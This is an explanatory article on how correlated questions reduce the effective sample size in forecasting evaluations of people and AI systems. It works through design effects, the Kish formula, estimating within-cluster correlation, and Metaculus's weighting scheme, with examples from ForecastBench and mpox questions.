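# Correlated questions and effective sample size in forecasting evaluations

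## Forecasting evaluations and why their questions are not independent

A forecasting evaluation measures how well a person, a group or an AI system assigns probabilities to future events. The organisers write questions with fixed criteria for deciding the answers, collect a probability for each question, and later compare the probabilities with what happened. The recorded outcome of a question is its resolution, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. AI researchers like the method partly because a model cannot have memorised the answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* entirely from questions about events that had not yet happened.

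The main result of a forecasting evaluation is an average score across questions, and readers tend to trust it more when there are many questions. That extra trust is justified only to the extent that the questions are independent. Dozens of them can depend on one election, one epidemic or one week in the stock market, and a forecaster who misjudges that event scores badly on all of them.

### How a forecast gets its score

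The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, and it falls without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

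Two 2024 questions from Metaculus, a website whose members publish probabilities for future events, illustrate the arithmetic. Both concern clade I mpox, a form of the viral disease mpox. The community forecast was 55% for *Will Zambia confirm Clade I mpox infections before October 1, 2024?* (2024) and 40% for *Will the US confirm Clade I mpox infections before October 1, 2024?*. Both questions resolved no.

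| Question | Forecast | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia before 1 October | 0.55 | 0 | 0.303 | −0.799 |
| United States before 1 October | 0.40 | 0 | 0.160 | −0.511 |
| Average | | | 0.231 | −0.655 |

Someone who answered 50% both times would have averaged a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, so the community did slightly better than a coin. Both scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, presents this property as the Brier score's main attraction.

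ForecastBench's leaderboard ranks AI systems and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, by their average scores. In a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It also warned that the results depend on which questions have resolved so far and may shift as more resolve. When gaps are this small, conclusions about who forecasts better depend on the size of the error bars.

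In a live evaluation, forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but it can take months or years. A backtest is faster because it uses questions that have already resolved and restricts the forecaster to earlier information. However, later information can leak through. When Paleka's group searched for "jan 6" with results limited to pages from before 2020, the search engine still returned articles on American politics. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saving the web pages in advance, as FutureSearch, a company that studies AI forecasting, did for 1,417 questions. Preventing leakage doesn't make the questions independent, because many questions from the same autumn can depend on the same election, whether the evaluation is live or a backtest.

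### What the square-root rule assumes

Two scores are too few to judge a forecaster's skill, so evaluators average many. The standard error of that average is its typical distance from the value it would approach over endlessly many such questions. If the n scores are independent, the standard error equals the standard deviation of a single score divided by the square root of n. With a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the standard error is 0.02 for a hundred questions and 0.01 for four hundred. It shrinks because bad luck on some questions offsets good luck on others.

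Luck cancels out across questions only if the questions are independent, meaning that a lucky result on one carries no information about luck on the next. When scores rise and fall together, the average varies more than it would if the questions were independent, so an error bar based on the question count is too narrow. In a 2024 account of how it compares AI bots with professional forecasters, Metaculus listed independence among the assumptions of the ordinary t-test and said that the most common practice is to treat correlated questions as independent. The design effect is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of the average. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

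### Fifteen countries, one outbreak

*Which countries will confirm Clade I mpox infections before January 1, 2025?* (NMorrison, 2024), posted on Metaculus in August 2024, has one question for each of 15 countries. How many independent questions do these 15 amount to when we use them to tell a good forecaster from a bad one?

In the extreme case, the virus reaches either all 15 countries or none. Suppose one forecaster gives every country a 10% chance and another gives every country 30%. If the virus stays contained, the first gets a Brier score of 0.01 on each question and the second gets 0.09, so the first wins each by 0.08. If it spreads everywhere, the scores are 0.81 and 0.49, and the second wins each by 0.32. Either way, the paired score differences (one forecaster's score minus the other's on the same question) are identical across all 15 questions, so their standard deviation is zero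 and the square-root formula gives a standard error of zero. An analyst who trusted this result would claim to know with certainty who forecasts better, based on a single event. Metaculus likewise concludes that, in this extreme case, the whole group would carry as much information as one question on whether any new country will confirm infections.

Outcomes in different countries are not perfectly correlated, because countries differ in their travel links and their capacity to detect a case. The community gave 55% for Zambia and 40% for the United States on questions with the same deadline, which suggests that its members took differences between countries into account. Metaculus judged that countries probably varied enough for each forecast to need some skill. The group therefore counts as more than one independent question but fewer than 15.

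The effective sample size is hard to establish, because one outbreak gives only one observation of the factor that the countries share. Metaculus acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often a matter of judgement, and it gives related questions weights below 1. Strictly, the judgement should be about how far the *scores* move together, because correlated outcomes are a problem only through their effect on scores. If the two forecasters had given the same probability as each other for every country, the difference between their scores would have been zero whatever the outcomes.

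### How questions come to depend on one another

Questions are most clearly dependent when one repeats another, since a hundred copies of one question give no more information than one. Tournament organisers usually wait weeks before repeating a question, and the world changes in that time, so the second instance adds some information, though less than a question on a new topic would. Forecasters may also copy earlier forecasts. In the Metaculus bot tournament, other people's forecasts on the first instance were generally visible by the time the second opened.

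Questions in a threshold ladder, which ask whether the same quantity will exceed different values, are logically dependent. For its bots, Metaculus replaced a numerical question about US GDP growth with yes-or-no questions such as whether growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. A yes to the second forces a yes to the first. Both resolve yes if growth is 5% and no if it is 1%, so a forecaster who is too pessimistic about the economy scores worse on both questions because of one mistake. Contests with a single winner have a similar structure. If 64 questions each ask whether a different team will win a basketball championship, a single tournament resolves them all, with one yes and 63 noes.

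Other questions are not logically linked, but their answers share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who faces political and economic questions about 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. A forecaster who expects the wrong winner will be wrong about loans, tariffs and appointments together.

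That last point weakens a common check on question sets, which is to rate how similar the questions are. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions. They aimed for diverse questions because correlation reduces statistical power. A language model compared random pairs of questions within each topic, rated 70% of the pairs completely different and found no duplicates. Yet 121 of the questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and 61 concerned the oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. Two questions can name different people and institutions and still depend on the same ceasefire, so although the ratings are good evidence against duplicates, they are much weaker evidence that the questions are independent.

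The more persistent a data series is, the more correlated the questions drawn from it are. Metaculus asked for the net favourability of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on 1 September and again on 1 October 2024. Polling averages move slowly, so a forecaster who misread them in September had a good chance of misreading them again in October.

Overlapping time windows have a similar effect. If an infection had been confirmed in Zambia before 1 October 2024, both the October and January questions for Zambia would have resolved yes. The questions for Zambia and the United States actually resolved no for October and yes for January. The longer window also tested the forecaster's sense of timing, but it added only three months of new events to the period both questions covered.

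All these ties produce clusters, which are groups of questions whose outcomes depend on the same event, data series or threshold ladder. A common shock can affect several clusters at once. Karger and colleagues write that a record high in the S&P 500 share index is probably independent of Spain winning the next men's World Cup, but strongly correlated with a US recession. A crash would affect the outcomes of questions on share prices, interest rates and unemployment, even if an analyst had put them in different clusters. Paleka and colleagues give the COVID-19 pandemic as an extreme example, the kind of event likely to affect virtually every question of practical interest.

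### Templates and the multiplication of questions

Automatic generation makes large question sets easy to produce, but it tends to produce related questions. ForecastBench draws on nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms where people write the questions (Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). The other five are databases, from which software produces questions by filling in a template. Karger and colleagues list how many questions each database contributed to the original question bank, and Paleka and colleagues reproduce the templates.

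| Database | Questions in the 2024 bank | What the template compares |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED (political violence and protest) | 3,220 | Events of one type in one country over 30 days, against the average of the preceding 360 days |
| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | A share's closing price on the resolution date, against its close on the forecast date |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Chess ratings and rankings, swimming records, the existence of vaccines |
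| FRED (economic series) | 166 | An interest rate or similar series, against its value on the forecast date |
| DBnomics | 52 | The temperature at a French weather station, against that on the forecast date |

ACLED alone supplied half of the bank's 6,435 questions. The benchmark's designers sample equally from each source so that conflict counts do not dominate a round, but this does not address dependence within a source. Every share-price question in a round starts from the same day, and those with the same resolution date also end together, so a general fall in the market makes "no" more likely for most of them. The weather questions may be even more strongly correlated. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe rounds of 250 market and 250 dataset questions. Splitting the dataset questions equally among five databases would take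 about 50 from each. For weather, that is nearly every French station in the bank, and one warm spell can cover most of France.

The original design multiplied the number of questions again by giving each dataset question eight resolution dates, from 7 days to 10 years after the forecast. All eight versions share a starting value. For conflict questions, the version that resolves after 7 days counts events over a 30-day window, 23 days of which have already passed when the forecast is due. That window overlaps by a week with the 30-day version's window, and both versions compare their counts with the same 360-day average. If that average was unusually low, every version is more likely to resolve yes.

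Half of each original set also consisted of combination questions, which paired two ordinary questions and required a probability for each of the four ways they could turn out. With eight dates, one pair produced 32 forecasts. In this way, a set of 1,000 questions yielded about 11,250 forecasts, according to the slides for ForecastBench (2025). The combinations test whether a model understands how events relate, but they add no new events, because the outcomes of the two component questions determine all four answers.

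Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' standing on the leaderboard rested on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, all from one round in July 2024. That round gave the human forecasters 200 questions, 90 of them from markets, so the 521 dataset questions come from about 110 underlying questions, each scored at nearly five dates on average.

A report is more informative when it gives both the number of questions and the number of event clusters. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) describes its final test as 1,173 questions in 947 clusters, which shows that most of its events have only one question. There may still be fewer than 947 independent observations, since a common shock could affect several clusters.

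### Dependence within a period and change between periods

All the correlations described so far are between questions from the same period. An evaluator can reduce them by spreading the questions over more unrelated events in that period, covering more countries and industries and asking about fewer thresholds for the same number. With enough unrelated events, the average score precisely measures how a forecaster performed under the conditions of that period, such as the third quarter of 2024.

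Forecasting habits that score well in one quarter may score badly in the next. For example, a forecaster who always leans towards "nothing will change" does well in a quiet season and badly in a turbulent one. Such a change in conditions is called a regime shift. Ten thousand more questions from the quiet season would only make the estimate of the quiet-season score more precise. Only questions from other periods can show how a forecaster handles a regime shift.

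Metaculus's live contests between bots and professional forecasters illustrate how much results can vary from quarter to quarter. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores of −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the next three quarters, where a negative score means that the bots did worse than the professionals. The 95% intervals overlap, so the changes could be due to chance, but they could also be due to new bots, a different mix of questions or a change in the world. The interval around a single quarter's score is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

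## Calculating how many independent questions a set is worth

The 15 mpox questions are worth more than one independent question but fewer than 15. To calculate how many, we need the correlation between scores in the group and some algebra that survey statisticians worked out in the twentieth century. Travel makes it much more expensive to interview 20 households scattered across a country than 20 in one village, but neighbours resemble one another, so the village sample gives a less precise average. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit Leslie Kish with coining the term "design effect" in 1965 for the ratio of the variance of the village sample's average to that of the scattered sample's. In a forecasting evaluation, questions correspond to households and events to villages.

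### The variance of an average of correlated scores

Suppose a set of n questions gives n scores, each with variance σ². The scores can be one forecaster's Brier scores or the paired score differences between two forecasters, and the algebra is the same. The variance of their sum is nσ² plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different questions. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. For two questions whose scores have correlation ρ, this is (σ²/2)(1 + ρ), so adding the second question halves the variance if ρ is 0 and leaves it at σ² if ρ is 1.

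Now put the questions into k clusters of m questions each, so that n = km. Scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and scores in different clusters have none. Each question has m − 1 partners in its own cluster, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρσ². Therefore:

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the questions were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n. The bracketed factor is therefore the design effect, and the effective sample size is n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) starts from the same assumptions and derives a more general formula that also allows for unequal cluster sizes and weights.

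A set of 300 questions in 10 clusters of 30, with ρ = 0.3, has a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7 and an effective sample size of 300 / 9.7, or about 31. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.2, dividing by the square root of 300 gives a standard error of 0.012, but the true figure is 0.036. The error bars should be about three times as wide because they widen with the square root of the design effect.

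Correlations can be much higher when many questions come from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. Its questions are not forecasts, but the arithmetic is the same. Across 30 language models, ρ ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, so all the questions on one rule were worth about 1.1 independent questions. Correcting for this correlation widened the 95% interval around an accuracy of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. In tests that treated each rule as a single observation, none of the four closest gaps between leading models was statistically significant.

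### Why more questions on the same events stop helping

When ρ is positive, we can think of each score as the sum of two parts. One part, with variance ρσ², is common to the whole cluster, and the other, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², belongs to the question alone. The variance of the average then splits the same way:

variance of the average = ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding questions to the same clusters shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the variance never falls below ρσ²/k. This is the variance k/ρ independent questions would give. With 10 clusters and ρ = 0.3, the set can't be worth more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33, independent questions, and the 300 questions are already close to that limit.

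Suppose the 300 questions have no clusters, but every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.05 because the same economic and political climate affects them all. The whole set behaves as one cluster, with m = n and k = 1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves this version of the formula for a language model's repeated answers to the same problem. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95, so the effective sample size is about 19. Adding more questions can't raise it above 1/ρ, or 20.

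| Questions | Effective size: 10 equal clusters, ρ = 0.3 within each | Effective size: correlation of 0.05 between every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 27.0 | 16.8 |
| 300 | 30.9 | 18.8 |
| 900 | 32.5 | 19.6 |
| 3,000 | 33.1 | 19.9 |
| Ceiling | 33.3 | 20.0 |

A correlation of 0.05 between all questions reduces the effective sample size more than a correlation of 0.3 within clusters because it affects many more pairs. When all scores have the same variance, the design effect is always 1 + (n − 1) times the average correlation over all pairs. Three hundred questions form 44,850 pairs, and only 4,350 of them lie within the ten clusters. If we count the correlation of the other pairs as zero, the average in the clustered set is 0.029, compared with 0.05 when every pair is correlated.

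Getting close to the ceiling takes many more questions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to show that matching n₀ independent observations takes n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ) correlated ones. With a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, 19 questions match 10 independent ones, 57 match 15, and 361 match 19. No number of questions matches 20, because the denominator is then zero.

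Repeated ratings by a language model are an extreme case of correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, for the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings of an item to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123, and no number of further ratings could raise it above 1.130.

Medical researchers face this ceiling when they can recruit more patients but not more hospitals. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues describe a trial that could enrol more pregnant women but had a fixed number of midwifery teams in its region. They show that the number of clusters must exceed ρ times the sample size that independent observations would require. By that rule, an evaluation with ρ = 0.3 needs more than 30 events to match 100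 independent questions, however many questions it asks about each event.

### Unequal clusters and common shocks

Real question sets rarely have equal clusters. A cluster of 40 questions contains 1,560 ordered pairs and a cluster of 10 contains 90, so large clusters contribute far more of the covariance than their share of the questions. Adding up the pairs gives the same formula as before, except that m becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This is a weighted average of the cluster sizes, equal to the expected size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen question.

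Kalton and colleagues give the example of five areas with 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The plain average is 20 and the weighted average is 26, which raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25 at ρ = 0.05. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the plain average as a reasonable approximation. This works for clusters of similar size, but not for a forecasting set dominated by one event. If 165 of the 300 questions are about a presidential election and 15 are about each of nine other events, the average cluster still has 30 questions, but the weighted average is 97.5. At ρ = 0.3, using the weighted average instead of the plain one lowers the effective sample size from 31 to 10.

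A common shock adds correlation between clusters as well. If scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ and scores in different clusters have a smaller correlation ρ₀, each question has m − 1 partners of the first kind and n − m of the other, so:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)ρ₀

In the earlier example of ten equal clusters with ρ = 0.3, setting ρ₀ to 0.05 raises the design effect from 9.7 to 23.2, so the 300 questions are worth about 13 independent questions. Even a ρ₀ of 0.01, which few people would notice in a scatter plot, lowers the effective sample size from 31 to 24. Adding new clusters increases the effective sample size, but only up to a limit of 1/ρ₀, because the same shock affects every cluster.

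### From correlated outcomes to correlated scores

So far ρ has been a correlation between scores, but it is easier to guess how far outcomes move together. For the gap between two forecasters, the connection between the two correlations follows from the definition of the Brier score. Let p_i and q_i be their probabilities on question i, and let y_i be the resolution. The paired score difference is:

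(p_i − y_i)² − (q_i − y_i)² = p_i² − q_i² − 2(p_i − q_i)y_i

The squared outcomes cancel, which leaves a straight line in y_i with slope −2(p_i − q_i). For the mpox forecasts of 10% and 30%, the difference is −0.08 + 0.4y_i. Once the forecasts are fixed, only the outcomes vary, so the covariance of two differences is the product of the slopes and the covariance of the outcomes:

covariance of the differences on i and j = 4(p_i − q_i)(p_j − q_j) × covariance of y_i and y_j

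Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, show that the difference between two forecasters' scores on a question is linear in the outcome for a broad class of scoring rules. With the log score, the slope is the gap between the two forecasters' log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a disagreement of the same number of percentage points counts for much more near 0% or 100%.

The product (p_i − q_i)(p_j − q_j) is positive if the same forecaster gives the higher probability on both questions and negative if each forecaster is higher on one. Suppose ten countries each have an even chance of an outbreak, any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, and the forecasters always differ by 20 percentage points. The design effect then depends on how many of the countries each forecaster gives the higher probability.

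| Countries where the first forecaster is higher / lower | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 / 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 / 3 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.5 | 20.0 |

A shared event reduces the effective sample size most when one forecaster leans the same way on every question in the cluster. If the leanings are evenly mixed, an outbreak helps that forecaster in half the countries and hurts in the other half, so most of the luck cancels and the ten questions are worth more than ten independent ones. Leaning the same way throughout is probably more common, since someone who thinks a virus spreads easily will tend to give higher probabilities for every country.

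The wording of questions can hide a consistent difference between two forecasters. Suppose one question asks whether the incumbent will win and another asks whether the challenger will. The forecaster who favours the incumbent more will give a higher probability than the other forecaster on the first question and a lower one on the second. The outcomes are also negatively correlated, so the two minus signs cancel and the covariance of the score differences is positive. Analysts should therefore compare which outcome of the event each forecaster favours, regardless of how the questions are worded.

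The covariance is different for a single forecaster's average score. The Brier score on question i is p_i² + (1 − 2p_i)y_i, so the covariance of the scores on questions i and j is (1 − 2p_i)(1 − 2p_j) times the covariance of the outcomes. Forecasts of 50% add no variance, and confident forecasts on the same side of 50% add the most. The same question set can therefore have one effective sample size for a model's own score and another for its lead over another forecaster.

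Weather researchers have also found that correlation between successive outcomes is an unreliable guide to correlation between forecast scores. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, simulated several systems and scored forecasts of each. In one system, successive outcomes were correlated but the scores were not. In another, the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation, the scores were correlated although the outcomes showed no linear correlation. They recommend checking the scores directly, by comparing averages of consecutive scores with averages of the same scores in random order. For one simulated weather-like system, averages of 16 consecutive scores had a variance of 0.15, compared with 0.05 after shuffling. This gives a design effect of about 3, though it is estimated from only eight averages.

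Lai and colleagues write the variance without covariance terms by comparing forecasts with the true probability of each event *given everything that has already happened*, including earlier outcomes in the set. In the all-or-nothing version of the mpox example, once the first country has resolved, that probability is 0 or 1 for the other 14. Their method therefore gives a narrow interval for how well the forecasters did given the way this outbreak went. An evaluator who wants to know which forecasters would do better over many possible outbreaks still needs the covariances.

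### Questions with only one winner

When exactly one of K candidates wins, the outcomes are negatively correlated. If every candidate has the same chance, the correlation between any two outcomes is −1/(K − 1). This is the lowest correlation that K equally correlated quantities can have, because a lower one would make the variance of their sum negative.

In surveys, Kalton and colleagues consider a negative ρ possible in theory but unlikely within a cluster. Kish and Frankel note that negative correlation reduces the variance in stratified samples, where the designers fix how many units come from each part of the population. Election questions often bring no such reduction, because forecasters who understand the contest give probabilities that add up to 100%.

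In a race between two candidates, suppose one forecaster gives them 70% and 30%, and the other gives 50% each. If the first candidate wins, the paired score difference is −0.16 on both questions, and if the second wins, it is 0.24 on both. The outcomes have a correlation of −1, but the differences have a correlation of +1, so the two questions count as one. With K equally likely candidates, the design effect is K/(K − 1), so the K questions are worth K − 1. This makes sense because the last probability follows from the others. The result assumes an open field. When only two candidates have a real chance and the forecasters disagree only about them, the questions on the other candidates add nothing, and the whole contest is worth one question.

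The bonus does appear when a forecaster's probabilities don't sum to 100%, as can happen when an AI system answers each question separately. Suppose there are five candidates, and an overconfident forecaster gives each a 30% chance of winning while a second forecaster gives each 20%. Whoever wins, the first averages a Brier score of 0.17 and the second 0.16 (lower is better), so luck in the election has no effect on the 0.01 gap.

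### Estimating ρ from scored questions

Once the questions have resolved, an analyst can estimate ρ by comparing how much scores vary between clusters with how much they vary within them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which reports an experiment on code editing, defines ρ as the share of variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks. The same definition applies to forecasts, with clusters in place of tasks.

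Suppose the scores within the ten clusters of 30 have a variance of 0.028 on average, and the ten cluster averages have a variance of 0.0129. Some of that 0.0129 is noise, since averages of 30 unrelated scores would still have a variance of 0.028 / 30, or about 0.0009. Subtracting the noise leaves a variance of 0.012 between clusters. The estimate of ρ is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.028), which is 0.3.

The estimate of ρ is imprecise mainly because the variance of the cluster averages is calculated from only ten numbers, whereas the variance within clusters has about 290 degrees of freedom. If the averages follow a normal distribution and the true ρ is 0.3, 95% of estimates would fall between roughly 0.10 and 0.49. The implied effective sample size would range from 80 down to 20, while the true value is 31. Asking more questions about the same ten events would hardly narrow these ranges. With 50 clusters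 of the same size, the estimates of ρ would mostly fall between 0.21 and 0.39.

Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic for forecasting, where much of the variation between clusters can come from rare upsets. If each event has a 10% chance of an upset, there is a 35% chance that ten events include none. The cluster averages will then look similar, and the estimate of ρ will be too low. The estimate can even be negative. Kalton and colleagues say this is common in survey samples, although the true value is almost always positive. With few clusters, a negative estimate is weak evidence that the questions are independent.

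In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of correlated questions on AI benchmarks and checked the formula against held-out results. For GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate many variants of each school mathematics problem, ρ was about 0.74. When Qiu estimated the variances from six original problems, the error in the predicted increase in the spread of scores ranged from −38% to +20%. With 15 or 24 problems, it ranged from about −12% to +16%. These ranges exclude the most extreme tenth of trials.

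An estimate of ρ is also specific to the system that produced the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034 across 129 AI submissions, but most values ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. The covariance formula gives another reason to expect this variation when comparing two forecasters, because ρ then depends on where they disagree. An analyst who uses an estimate of ρ from a different pair assumes that both pairs' disagreements follow the same pattern.

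Scores in a cluster can resemble one another for different reasons, and a high ρ doesn't distinguish between them. When Qiu accounted for the difficulty of the programming tasks, the median fell to 0.012, so a large part of the apparent effect of sharing a project came from some projects having harder tasks. In forecasting, two clusters may differ because of luck on the underlying events or because a forecaster is better at economics than at wars. Both kinds of variation matter to an evaluator who wants to generalise to new topics, but one who has fixed the mix of topics in advance should remove the stable differences between topics before estimating ρ.

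A correlation shared by every question is even harder to estimate, because it cannot be detected from a single question set. A common shock that adds the same amount to all 300 scores does not change the variation within or between clusters. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.3 and ρ₀ = 0.05, the analyst would estimate ρ at about 0.26 and report an effective sample size of 35, when the true figure is 13. Estimating ρ₀ requires question sets exposed to different shocks, and each set provides only one observation.

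## Grouping and weighting related questions

Any estimate of ρ depends on how the analyst groups the questions, which is a matter of judgment. Two analysts who group the same 300 questions differently will report different effective sample sizes from identical scores. A written procedure lets other people check the grouping. Analysts should apply it before the questions resolve, because anyone who already knows the scores can usually find a grouping that makes a favoured result look more certain. Metaculus, for example, planned to set each question's weight on the day it opened, starting in the fourth quarter of 2024.

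### Forming the clusters

It is easiest to begin with the strongest ties, which need the least judgement, and work outwards.

1. Merge duplicates and threshold ladders. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* gives an example from its 2024 tournament for AI bots: would the total value of all cryptocurrencies on 29 September be above $1.5 trillion, above $2 trillion, or between the two? These were three separate questions, but any two of the answers determine the third.
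2. Add questions that the same event will decide. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets. It treats "Who will win the 2025-26 NBA Championship?" as one event, with a yes-or-no market for each team.
3. Add questions that draw on the same data series, such as the September and October questions on Donald Trump's favourability.
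4. List the common shocks that could affect several clusters, but leave those clusters separate. A fall in share prices could change both the total value of cryptocurrencies and the answer to another of Metaculus's 2024 questions, whether Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company.

When it is unclear whether two questions belong in the same group, the analyst can ask how much learning one answer would change the forecast on the other. If both questions have the same probability p, the correlation between their outcomes is the rise in the second forecast after a yes on the first, divided by 1 − p. Suppose both probabilities are 30%. If a yes on one would raise the other to 60%, the correlation is 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, and the questions belong together. If it would raise the other only to 33%, the correlation is 0.04, which is too weak to justify grouping them, but the shared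 cause should go on the list of common shocks.

Applying this test pair by pair can link almost all the questions into one enormous cluster. For example, an interest-rate decision affects share prices, share prices affect whether a company lists on the stock market, and the listing affects the answer to a question about its chief executive. To prevent such chains, analysts should compare each new question with the event at the centre of the cluster, not with whichever member it most resembles.

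Language models can help sort questions into groups. Phil Godzin, who built the best bot in Metaculus's tournament in the last quarter of 2024, suspects that much of its success came from asking a model to group related questions and forecast them in batches. His experience is with forecasting, so an evaluator would still need to check for questions that look unrelated but depend on the same event. Batching probably also raises ρ, because forecasts made together are more likely to err in the same direction.

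### These events or new events

The right clusters also depend on what the analyst wants to claim. In the earlier set of 300 questions in ten equal clusters, with ρ = 0.3, an analyst may want to claim only that one forecaster did better on these ten events. The events are then fixed, and chance affects only which questions the organisers asked about them. The standard error includes only the variance specific to individual questions, and is about 0.010. If the analyst wants to claim that the same forecaster would do better on ten new events, the standard error must also include the variance between events, which raises it to the full 0.036.

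People usually consult a leaderboard to learn how a forecaster will do on new events, so the event is usually the right cluster. Someone who wants to know how a model will do on unfamiliar subjects needs broader clusters, each containing all the questions on one subject.

Clusters that are too narrow make the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the analyst splits the questions about each of the ten events into three clusters of ten, perhaps by region, even though scores from different regions still have a correlation of 0.3. The calculated design effect falls from 9.7 to 3.7, and the claimed effective sample size rises from 31 to 81. A nominal 95% interval would be 38% too narrow and contain the true value only about 77% of the time.

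Clusters that are too broad waste information. If the analyst merges ten unrelated events into five pairs, the spread of the cluster averages still gives roughly the right standard error, but a spread is harder to estimate from five numbers than from ten. The standard small-sample correction multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of 2.26, which makes the interval about a fifth wider. With only two clusters, the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval is almost useless. Merging doubtful cases is safer than separating them, unless the number of clusters is already small. An analyst can also report the result under both groupings to show how much it depends on the choice.

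### Metaculus's weights

Besides widening the error bars, an evaluator can give related questions less weight. In its 2024 proposal, Metaculus gave an independent question a weight of 1. A repeated question got a weight of 1/k on its k-th appearance, so its second appearance counted for 1/2. In a group of N logically related questions, such as a threshold ladder, each question got a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). For questions that were merely similar, such as the favourability ratings, Metaculus used its judgement.

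About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1, and the other 60% had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. That range is narrow because the formula's weights decrease slowly with group size when groups are small. Each question in a group of two gets a weight of 0.53, and each question in a group of six, the largest in the tournament, gets 0.40.

Metaculus offered the formula as reasonable for small groups, without deriving it from a correlation, but we can calculate the correlation it implies. If N questions have correlation ρ, each should have a weight w equal to the inverse of the design effect, 1 / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Rearranging gives ρ = (1/w − 1) / (N − 1).

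For comparison, suppose a ladder of N thresholds divides the possible values into N + 1 equally likely ranges, and one forecaster's probability is higher than the other's by the same number of percentage points at every threshold. The number of yes answers is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to N, so its variance is N(N + 2)/12. If the questions were independent, the variance would be N(N + 2) / [6(N + 1)]. The design effect is the ratio of the two, (N + 1)/2, which corresponds to a ρ of exactly 0.5 however long the ladder is.

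| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ | Effective size of the simple ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The formula matches the ladder exactly for three questions but is too severe for two, which it treats almost as duplicates. This is because the formula would give a single question a weight of 0.5, whereas Metaculus gives it 1. Adding a second related question therefore raises the total by only 0.06, and adding a third raises it by 0.44, although each extra question on the same subject should normally add less than the one before.

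The formula gives long ladders too much weight. Their total weight keeps growing with the logarithm of N, but the simple ladder is never worth more than two questions.

In a contest with only one winner, the appropriate total weight depends on how many contestants have a real chance. The formula gives the 64 basketball questions a total weight of about six, which suits a contest with about seven equal favourites. The total should be 63 if all 64 teams are equally likely to win, and one if the race is between two favourites. Any formula based on N alone gives the same total in all three cases.

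The rule for repeats implies a weaker correlation. Two appearances of a question have a total weight of 1.5, which is the effective sample size of two questions with a correlation of 1/3. However, Metaculus also lowered these weights because bots could copy earlier forecasts, so the weights reflect judgements about both correlation and how much skill a repeat tests.

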